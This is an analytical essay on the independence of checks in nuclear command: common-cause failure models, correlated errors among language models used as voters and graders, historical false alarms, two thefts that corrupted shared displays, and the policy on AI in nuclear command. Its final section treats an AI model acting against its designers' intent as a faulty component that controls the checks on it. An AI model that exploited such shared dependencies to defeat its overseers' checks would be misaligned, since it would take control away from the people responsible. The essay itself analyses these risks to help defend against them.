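The official measure counts only valid orders, so it doesn't measure how often a crew would obey an invalid one. A crew that skipped authentication and obeyed every order would score very well. Hayes mentions no target or test result for false acceptance in the instruction, and no official figure appears to be public. He recommends that future tests record how reliably the system verifies that messages are authentic and unaltered. The services may already have such figures in secret, and crews may well practise rejecting bad messages.

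Such a figure would be much harder to obtain than one for delivery. As a rule of thumb, testers need about 3*n* attempts without an error to be 95% confident that errors happen less than once in *n* attempts. Around 300 transmissions without a failure would show that a link fails less than 1% of the time. To show that crews accept fewer than one false order in 1,000, testers would have to send them about 3,000 convincing false orders and see every one rejected. Confirming the 3 in a million from the two-of-three rule would take about a million error-free attempts. In practice, people calculate numbers that small by multiplying the error rates of separate routes, which is valid only if those routes fail independently.

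## Testing whether two checks are independent

Two checks are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other has failed. Checks that look different, such as a printed code and a telephone call, may not be independent, because they often rely on the same people, equipment or information.

### Listing what each check relies on

The following procedure works for any pair of checks, nuclear or not:

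1. Write down the error that both checks should catch, such as an order that the president never gave.
2. List the secrets, software, hardware, people, information and power that each check relies on.
3. Trace each item back to whoever made, supplied or maintains it.
4. Mark everything that appears on both lists.
5. For each shared item, ask whether one fault in it could make both checks pass when they should fail.

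People are most likely to skip the third step. In 1961, commanders thought their communication lines were separate because they had not traced them to the relay station where the lines met.

Suppose a missile crew could compare an order with its sealed card and also telephone the command centre. The lists might look like this.

| | Sealed card | Telephone call | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Code on the card | Code that identifies whoever answers | Yes, if one agency prints both |
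| Software | Program that prepares the message | Program that connects the call | Probably not |
| Hardware | Radio receiver | Telephone line | Only if both signals pass through the same equipment |
| People | The crew and the officers who sent the order | The crew and the officer who answers | Yes |
| Information | The command centre's belief that the president gave the order | The same belief | Yes |
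| Power | The launch centre's supply | The launch centre's supply | Yes |

A power cut would stop both checks. The crew might then miss a genuine order, but it wouldn't accept a false one unless the rules allowed it to skip a check that wasn't working. It is more dangerous that both checks rely on the same information. If an impostor has fooled the command centre, the code will match and the officer who answers the telephone will honestly confirm the order.

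The two checks are fairly independent tests of whether the message came from the command centre, but they amount to only one check on whether the president gave the order. Calling somebody in the room with the president would add a second, because that person would have different information.

### Putting a number on what is shared

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure for one fault that defeats several checks at once. The simplest way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model. Let *Q* be the probability that a check fails, which here means that it passes a false order. Let *β* (beta) be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause affecting every check. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power plants in the United States, splits the total this way:

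*Q* = (1 − *β*)*Q* + *βQ*

The first term covers failures that affect one check alone, and the second covers those that affect all of them. Three checks can all fail because each has its own separate fault or because one shared cause defeats them together, so the probability that all three fail is about:

((1 − *β*)*Q*)³ + *βQ*

If three checks each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If a tenth of each check's failures instead come from a common cause that makes all three fail, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The probability that all three fail independently is 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. Together, these make all three checks fail about once in a thousand times, a thousand times as often as when nothing is shared.

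| Number of checks | Nothing shared | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Four | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

When a tenth of failures have a shared cause, a third check adds very little and a fourth adds almost nothing. Removing something the checks share would help far more. At most one failure in 10,000 could have a shared cause if shared causes are to add no more than the one-in-a-million risk from separate faults. Nobody could confirm that rate from experience without recording tens of thousands of failures.

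The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always defeats every check, but in reality it might defeat only two out of three. The NRC's plant models allow for this by using counts of how many components failed in each recorded event. Suppose that, of 100 events in groups of three components, 95 involved one component, three involved two and two involved all three. If each component still fails once in 100 times, all three fail together about once in 4,900. Nearly all of that risk comes from the two events in which everything failed, so one more or one fewer such event in the records would change that probability by about half.

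### How good the estimates are

The NRC bases its numbers on equipment failures that power companies report to an industry database. A national laboratory searches the reports for failures with a common cause, and it found 341 such events between 1989 and 2021. This is a small number to divide among many kinds of pumps, valves and generators, so the analysts started from an average over all types of equipment and adjusted it with recent data for each type. The NRC says that starting from one overall average can make the estimates significantly too high or too low, and it is moving to separate averages for groups such as pumps and valves.

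Deciding which components belong together also takes judgement. Under the industry's standard, analysts consider whether components share a design, an environment, operating conditions or maintenance. But the NRC says there is no guidance on how to weigh these factors, such as when having different manufacturers makes two pumps different enough to be grouped separately. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1998, the packing failed in feedwater pumps driven by electric motors and in one driven by a steam turbine. The plant used different drives so that one fault wouldn't stop all its pumps, but the pumps themselves had similar parts.

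These estimates are much less reliable for deliberate deception. A pump's past failures help predict its future ones, but an attacker looks for whatever the checks share and can wait until exploiting it will defeat them all. If an attacker controls a shared display, *β* is close to 1, however rarely that display has failed by accident. Past records also contain no examples of new kinds of attack. The list of shared items is therefore more useful for deception than any estimate of *β*. Each item that could make every check pass needs its own protection, or the checks that rely on it should count as one.

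### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Checks can also fail together when they have no component in common. The best-known evidence comes from software. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

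Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared each program's 241 results per test with those of a heavily tested reference program.

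Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, gave fully correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the ways this can happen. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. Different backgrounds didn't prevent shared faults. In the early analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

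Knight and Leveson counted a test as a joint failure even if the programs gave different wrong answers, which a vote might have caught. They also warned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. They concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of the method still criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

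The procedure above would probably have classed these programs as independent, because the students shared no code and the two groups were half a continent apart. But the students worked from the same specification and were prone to the same common mistakes in geometry. Similarly, two officers who learned the same procedure from the same manual could misread an unusual message in the same way.

### Errors that language models share

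Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI language models from several companies in place of the students. Each model wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the same kind of entrance test.

In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Using different programming languages helped little. Among pairs of programs in different languages that had both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

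Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. But the benefit was uneven. More than half the single programs never failed, so voting could not improve on them, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured more directly how much benefit is lost when failures aren't independent. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and calculated how much voting would have improved the results if the failures had been independent. The actual improvement was 43% of that for groups of three programs and 44% for groups of five. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure was less than 30%.

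Models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that more accurate models won't automatically be better checks on each other.

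A model's name and maker reveal little about its independence. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. They also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

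Later studies found the same pattern in other subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from three leading companies on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap may reflect weaker models outvoting stronger ones. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that one of the models had given.

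None of these studies tested models on military messages, and most of the models are no longer the newest. But the studies cover programming, general knowledge, law and forecasting, and the errors didn't look independent in any of them. Anyone who wants to count two models as two checks should have to measure how often they fail together on the task they would be given.

### Satellites, radars and the false attack of 1979

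In the US warning system, satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and radars detect radio echoes from the missile once it rises above their horizon. Because they detect different signals, few natural events can cause a false alarm in both. In 1960 radio echoes from the rising moon caused a false missile warning at a radar in Greenland, but the moon does not look like a rocket engine to a heat sensor. In 1983 sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a false alarm in a Soviet warning satellite, but it would have given a radar nothing to detect.

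Waiting for both satellites and radars to report an attack takes time, since a radar can't detect a missile from Russia until well into its flight. Satellites give 25 to 30 minutes of warning and radars about 15, so the second report might come 10 to 15 minutes after the first, leaving the president little time to decide.

The sensors may also disagree during a real attack. Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, summarized a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter. Carter thought different sensors were very unlikely to give the same false alarm on the same day unless they shared a failure. But he wrote that conflicting data were "not an aberration, but the norm", so officers who insisted on perfect agreement might reject a genuine warning. He also thought that too many extra sensors could make both false alarms and missed attacks more likely, because officers would have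 more contradictions to explain and the computers combining the data would become more complicated.

Those computers can undo the advantage of having different sensors. On 9 November 1979, displays at the air defence headquarters in Colorado, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup centre in Maryland all showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that the sensors had detected nothing, and ended the alert after six minutes. The president's airborne command post also took off, but only after officers had declared the alarm false.

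The usual explanation is that data from an exercise got into the live system. In Hayes's slightly different summary, based on Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*, staff were testing software on a new computer that also supported the real displays, and they could never reproduce the error. In both accounts, simulated missiles appeared on screens meant to show real ones.

Four command centres saw the same attack on their screens, but this was no better evidence than one centre seeing it, because all four had received the same false data from a shared computer. If an officer in Omaha had telephoned the Pentagon to ask what its screens showed, the Pentagon would have truthfully reported the same attack, and the call would have added no evidence. The officers who called the sensor stations got their answer from equipment that the shared computer could not affect.

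This had nearly happened once before, on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A radar station in New Jersey was running a test that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came into view. The operators took the combination for an attack and warned Strategic Air Command. Other radars should have exposed the mistake, but they weren't working, and nobody had told the operators to expect the satellite. According to Hayes, the lack of an explosion in Florida a few minutes after the predicted impact showed that the alarm was false. That check was also independent, but it would come too late to help in a real attack.

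### Two thefts in which the report was false

The false report in 1979 was an accident, but thieves have since created the same situation deliberately by taking control of a system that both makes payments and reports on them.

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They used its connection to SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment orders, to ask the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for almost $1 billion in 35 payments. The orders passed authentication because they came from Bangladesh Bank's system. The New York Fed paid five, worth $101 million. The $20 million sent to Sri Lanka was recovered, but $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines, and much of it disappeared through casinos.

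Bangladesh Bank had a second check, a printer that automatically produced a record of each payment so that staff could notice any they hadn't made. BAE Systems, a defence and security company that analysed the thieves' software, found that the software also interfered with these records. Staff saw that the printer had stopped and assumed it was an ordinary fault. The New York bank questioned some of the payments, but its messages went to the same SWIFT system during a weekend in Bangladesh, and nobody answered in time.

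The bank nominally had an order, a printed confirmation and a query from the paying bank, but all three relied on the same computers. The Sri Lankan payment failed because another bank handling it noticed that the recipient's name was misspelled and asked about it. The thieves controlled nothing at that bank, so they couldn't stop its staff from noticing.

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, was much larger. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer. The FBI blamed North Korea. Investigators found that the thieves had compromised a computer belonging to a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transfers. The page showed a routine transfer, but the transaction the staff signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

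Each signer at Bybit had a separate key, but they all relied on the same page to see what they were signing, so adding more signers who trusted that page would have made no difference. Their signing devices could have served as a second display, but they did not show the transfer in a form that people could easily check.

### Testing checks in practice

A dependency audit applies the procedure at the start of this section to a real system. The auditors should be people who don't run the checks, and they need permission to trace each wire, program and printed code to its source. US regulators already require something like this for emergency telephone calls. Under rules from 2013, companies that carry 911 calls must certify each year whether they have audited the physical routes of their most important lines and removed any point where one break would cut them all. If they haven't, they must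 explain what they have done instead. The certification is annual because routine maintenance can move two lines into the same cable without anyone noticing. An upgrade can also make separate checks depend on the same part, as the new computer did in 1979.

Audits find shared equipment more easily than shared habits of thought. To find shared habits, testers can plant false reports and count how many get past each check and how many get past both. Nogueira and colleagues use a formula to calculate how many should get past both if the checks are independent. If one check misses 20 of 1,000 planted reports and the other misses 30, both should miss about 20 × 30 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6. If both miss the same 12, they are not independent. The testers should also see whether those 12 were unusually difficult, because checks that all fail on difficult cases give little protection against them.

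Measuring joint misses takes even more tests than measuring the misses of one check. Suppose that each of two checks misses one false report in 100. In 1,000 tests, independent checks would miss about 0.1 reports together, and checks with a tenth of their failures in common would miss about one. A run with no joint misses would be weak evidence of independence, because the checks with shared failures would also produce such a run about a third of the time. With 10,000 tests, the expected numbers are one and 11, which are much easier to tell apart. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, argues that for the failure rates required of the most critical systems, no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

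A quicker method is to put the false report into the source that both checks share. If testers show an invented attack on a display that two officers use, one trial may reveal whether either would consult another source. Airport X-ray machines similarly add images of weapons to pictures of harmless bags to test whether operators notice them. The test is realistic because operators don't know which images are false.

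A realistic test of a nuclear command system can be mistaken for an attack. Both the 1962 and the 1979 alarms began with simulated data that people took for real. Testers should therefore use a separate copy of the system that has no connection to the forces. They also need a way to tell everyone involved that the test is over, and it must not depend on the equipment under test. In 1971, broadcasters waited 40 minutes for a cancellation they could verify.

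Testers can also disconnect one component and watch what happens to the others. Netflix ran a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours, so that engineers would find hidden dependencies before a real breakdown exposed them. If officers switch off the computer behind one warning display and a supposedly separate display also goes blank, they have found something the two share. It is more worrying if the second display is supposed to depend on the first but still shows that all is normal, because its data may be old.

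Such experiments are risky on a live launch system because a disconnected squadron can't receive a genuine order. The Air Force could disconnect a training site instead, but a training site may not have the shared cable or badly installed circuit card that causes problems in the real system. As a compromise, it could disconnect a small part of the real system during planned maintenance, when commanders have already arranged for other forces to cover for it.

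Disconnecting a check also tests how people respond when its reports stop. At Bangladesh Bank, the stopped printer was the best available sign that something was wrong, but the staff treated it as a nuisance. A bank could unplug its printer without warning a few times a year and time how long staff take to call the New York Fed.

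## Automation and AI in nuclear command today

Tracing what two checks share requires knowing which parts of nuclear command are already automated. Much of the automation is old. A computer fed the screens that showed a false Soviet attack in 1979, and machines have forwarded messages to missile bases for decades. Most publicly documented automation follows fixed rules written by programmers. AI, meaning software that learns patterns from data, is newer, and public evidence of its use mainly concerns warning and network defence.

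### What software does now

| Function | In service | Funded or in development | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sensors that detect and track launches semi-automatically | Machine learning to remove false tracks, and tools to combine data from many sensors | AI that decides whether an attack is real |
| Planning | Software for building strike plans | AI planning tools, used so far in conventional war | AI that picks nuclear targets in a crisis |
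| Drafting the order | Officers following classified procedures | Classified | AI that writes the message |
| Relay | Automated message network to the forces | New relay aircraft | AI that reroutes orders around damage |
| Network defence | Extent classified | AI to protect nuclear networks from intruders | AI that cuts off part of the network by itself |
| Status reporting | Consoles that show the condition of missiles | A data network shared by the whole military | One AI summary that every command centre reads |

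The AI work on missile warning is the best documented. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that existing systems track possible launches semi-automatically but rely on human operators to interpret the data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the U.S. Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is probably a missile. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, has since announced plans for a tool to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

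Agahi also discusses uses that are still only ideas. AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Technical faults have caused several false alarms, which makes the second idea appealing. But it would not have caught the 1979 error, because the sensors were working and the false data entered at a computer downstream of them.

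Planners at Strategic Command already build strike plans with software, but it is much less clear whether they use AI for nuclear plans. Scharre and Depp (2026), two defence analysts interviewed by War on the Rocks, noted that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. The Pentagon could adapt those AI tools for nuclear planning, but their use against Iran is not evidence that it has done so.

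The procedures officers use to draft an emergency action message are classified, and almost nothing about them is public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drafting a computer does, or whether any AI is involved.

More is known about how orders are relayed. The Air Force's Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which sends messages to nuclear forces, used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. The consoles that the Air Force installed in Minuteman launch centres in the 1990s include equipment for rapidly processing messages from higher headquarters. These machines need no AI to forward and display messages.

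Most of the publicly documented new money for relaying launch orders goes to aircraft, radios and satellites. The Navy is buying a successor to the E-6B, and the Senate Armed Services Committee earlier sought extra money to modernize communications with missile submarines, according to Arms Control Today's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that modernizing nuclear command, communications and warning would cost $79 billion over ten years. That total doesn't show how much will go to AI.

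Scharre and Depp named network defence as an area where the Pentagon is still bringing AI into nuclear systems. Software that only watches for intruders can't write or approve an order. If the software is also allowed to disconnect a suspicious line, it could block a genuine order by mistake, so its permissions matter as much as its accuracy.

The AI failure most relevant to status reporting happened outside nuclear command, and the evidence for it is thin. *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, an article in the Western Journal, a partisan outlet, describes an AI-assisted intelligence report from spring 2026 that wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts related to nuclear weapons. The report nearly led to an American operation to board the ship. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist quoted in the article, said an analyst appeared to have used a chatbot to help write the report,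 but he was relying on press accounts.

### Joining nuclear communications to the wider network

In 2022 the Pentagon published a strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services. One of the strategy's five lines of effort was to integrate nuclear command and communications with the new network.

There are good reasons to connect nuclear and conventional command systems. The two forces already share some satellites and radios. A commander who sees a warning radar go silent needs to know whether a conventional attack hit it. More connections could also give messages more routes around damaged equipment.

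The danger depends on how closely the engineers join the two networks. They might pass selected reports through a guarded gateway and keep everything else separate, or they might build a shared data layer, which many programs read and update. Suppose a program wrongly marks a radar station as destroyed. With separate systems, an officer in Omaha might notice that another display still shows the station working. With a shared layer, the warning display, the status report and the planning software would all show it destroyed, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Corrections would spread just as quickly, but only after somebody noticed the error.

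Restricting data to one direction gives only partial protection. A gateway could stop conventional users from sending anything to launch crews, but if it lets in warning data, it will also let in false warning data. A shared layer would also remove some of the protection that comes from having a variety of systems, as there is now.

RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study for the British government, found a similar trade-off in non-nuclear command networks. New technology can make them more resilient and better coordinated, but extra connections give an attacker more ways in and make commanders more dependent on data. The study also warned about relying on commercial satellites, cloud services and cables that the military doesn't control.

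Outsiders can't easily judge how far the nuclear part of the plan has progressed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a comprehensive framework to guide its investments in the joint network and measure progress. Some in Congress also want closer integration of conventional and nuclear forces. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a national centre for "conventional-nuclear integration" within the Air Force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). That provision concerns military capabilities in general and doesn't require a shared data layer.

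### What the rules cover

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, contains the broadest American commitment to human control. It promised to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must act before a process can continue, for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former official who suggested such a commitment in 2021, recalled on ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon staff found the idea strange and let it through partly because they had bigger worries. Britain and France made similar commitments in 2022.

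Read naturally, "informing" and "executing" cover the warnings that reach the president and the messages that carry out his decision. But the sentence doesn't specify what the person in the loop has to check, so an officer who reads an AI summary and passes it on would arguably satisfy it.

The commitment is also a policy that a president can change without Congress. The Biden administration repeated it in a framework that accompanied NSM-25, a 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. In June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), so the framework's version may have lapsed unless the administration kept it elsewhere. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the new memorandum orders an updated directive on autonomous weapons and directs agencies to ensure that prior approval is required before anyone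 can disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This requirement could help auditors, since a supplier's update can change what two checks have in common.

China has accepted a narrower principle, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps before or after it. After President Biden met President Xi Jinping in November 2024, both governments affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call this an agreement, but that getting the same sentence into both countries' accounts of the meeting was a success.

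Congress came closest to addressing authentication in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the validation of communications from command authorities" and the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires positive human action. A crew's comparison of codes is one way of validating such a communication. However, the section sets no test for whether AI has compromised that check and doesn't require a person to perform it. It mentions early-warning networks only as something AI might improve.

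The latest enacted National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), for fiscal year 2026, became law on 18 December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, including one that sets up a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials on future AI. Another, described in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117*, concerns AI research at the agency that maintains the warheads. Neither the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* nor Liang's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (2026) mentions a new rule on AI in nuclear command. Both are selective overviews, so the omission is weak evidence that the act contains no such rule.

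A stricter rule has stalled in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House narrowly passed its own, less detailed version in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain.

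| Text | Status | Launch decision | Messages | Warnings and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 posture review | Executive policy | Covered | Covered by "executing" | Covered by "informing" |
| 2024 US–China statement | Political statement | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2025 act, Section 1638 | Policy stated in law | Human action required to carry it out | Validation named | No human check required |
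| Senate draft for 2027, nuclear clause | Not enacted | AI prohibited | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

So existing rules cover more than the launch decision, but none of these texts requires the people who check a message or report to have information from a source other than the system that produced it. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The magazine's November issue has a second feature on the subject, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*.

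### The argument over how much AI to use

Officials who favour AI generally want it to help people decide faster and with better information. McGuire said that "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) was a "profoundly wrong" summary of US policy. He expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning and detection, as long as the decision to use nuclear weapons stays with the president. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, warned in a speech reported in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* that AI could help adversaries improve cyberattacks and choose targets faster, leaving commanders less time to decide.

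This is a sensible reason to process warnings faster, since a president may have only a few minutes, though he might not use the saved time to think. Agahi doubts that more information necessarily produces better decisions, because a system that detects launches well may not account for the politics that would show whether a launch is an attack. She cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

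Scharre and Depp think that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon for now. They think its main effort is going into intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. This fits the public record, which documents conventional uses much better, but secrecy about nuclear uses would produce the same pattern.

Critics worry that these conventional tools will influence a nuclear crisis before anyone drafts an order. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* focuses on "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, by sabotage, cyberattack or bombing. If commanders believe, because of AI, that an enemy is about to launch, they may strike first and start the war that the system predicted. The president would still have full control of his own weapons, and the strike would not break a rule about the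 launch decision.

The article's main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for AI to support strategic decisions. The New Republic reports that its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78% accuracy rate covers many kinds of predictions, so it is little guide to how well the software would predict a nuclear attack, where such a rate would be alarming. Rhombus officials claim that the software once helped to calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. The contract shows that the Air Force is buying such advice, but it doesn't establish that anyone has connected that advice to nuclear command.

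A few writers want to automate much more. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed considering an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the forces according to decisions made in advance. This would protect strongly against failing to retaliate, but it would also let a false warning start a war. The United States also needs such a system less than a country whose forces could be destroyed in a first strike, because American submarines at sea could still retaliate hours later.

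### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the best-known system of this kind. It is called Perimeter, went on duty in 1985, and was meant to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership and cut the usual links. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on the recollections of Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on the system, describes roughly these steps:

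1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on, which gives permission in advance.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the military leadership still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, a small crew in a deep bunker can launch command rockets.
5. The rockets fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

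The final step, relaying the launch signal, is automated. In a test in November 1984, the signal from a command rocket launched a ballistic missile at a distant test range. In the earlier steps, unlike in the American procedure, nobody has to identify a leader or authenticate a new order. The advance permission replaces the president's call, and the crew acts on the sensor readings and the silence. The American Furtherance instructions, which President Johnson changed in 1968, had also given permission in advance.

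People who worked on or studied Perimeter disagree about how much humans control it. Hoffman writes that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, leaving the last decision to the officers in the bunker. In interviews after the Cold War, however, some former Soviet officials described a trigger that needed no crew. Yarynich's first-hand knowledge makes Hoffman's account more convincing for the system of the 1980s, but it is weaker evidence about the present one. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said that Perimeter was still on duty, but Russia has not published how it works.

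Yarynich thought the system could make war less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was assured could wait out an uncertain warning instead of firing at once. That benefit depends on the explosions and the dead links being good evidence of an attack. A nuclear accident during a communications failure could produce both, as nearly happened near the Thule radar station in 1968. Even if the officers in the bunker can refuse to fire, they would have to rely on the system's own readings, with nobody left to call, and would have little chance of recognizing a false alarm.

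## Which checks survive when one system writes, relays and reports

If the officers in Perimeter's bunker ever had to decide whether to fire, their information about events would come from the same system that would relay their order. Suppose the United States went further and had one automated system draft the emergency action message once the president has decided, carry that message and any replies on every route, and supply situation reports to the president, the command centre and the launch crews. People would still make the decision, compare the codes and turn the keys.

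No public source shows such a system in service. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command and communications. He thought it almost certain that AI would enter the intelligence and conventional systems around them. The US network also has more than 200 separate systems, so it is very far from being a single system. The hypothetical is extreme, which makes it easier to see what each check depends on.

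Some plans point in this direction. Air Force and Space Force officers quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* hoped that AI would help orders reach their destination quickly and securely, though they insisted that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's plan to join nuclear communications to its wider network also relies on AI to make sense of incoming data. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation becomes more attractive to governments that fear losing the ability to retaliate, and that a government afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that only a few trusted people controlled them.

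The military could end up with a single system without planning to, if it upgraded its drafting, relay and reporting software separately and later moved all three onto one platform because it was cheaper to maintain. It is unclear who would stop this. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand AI in nuclear command.

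### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on the usual checks in such a system is short:

1. A check protects against a faulty component only if it relies on something that the component cannot control.
2. This system controls the routes, the reports and the replies.
3. Therefore, only checks that rely on something else survive.

"Faulty" covers a programming error, an intruder, and an AI model that behaves in a way its designers did not intend. The argument is the same for all three.

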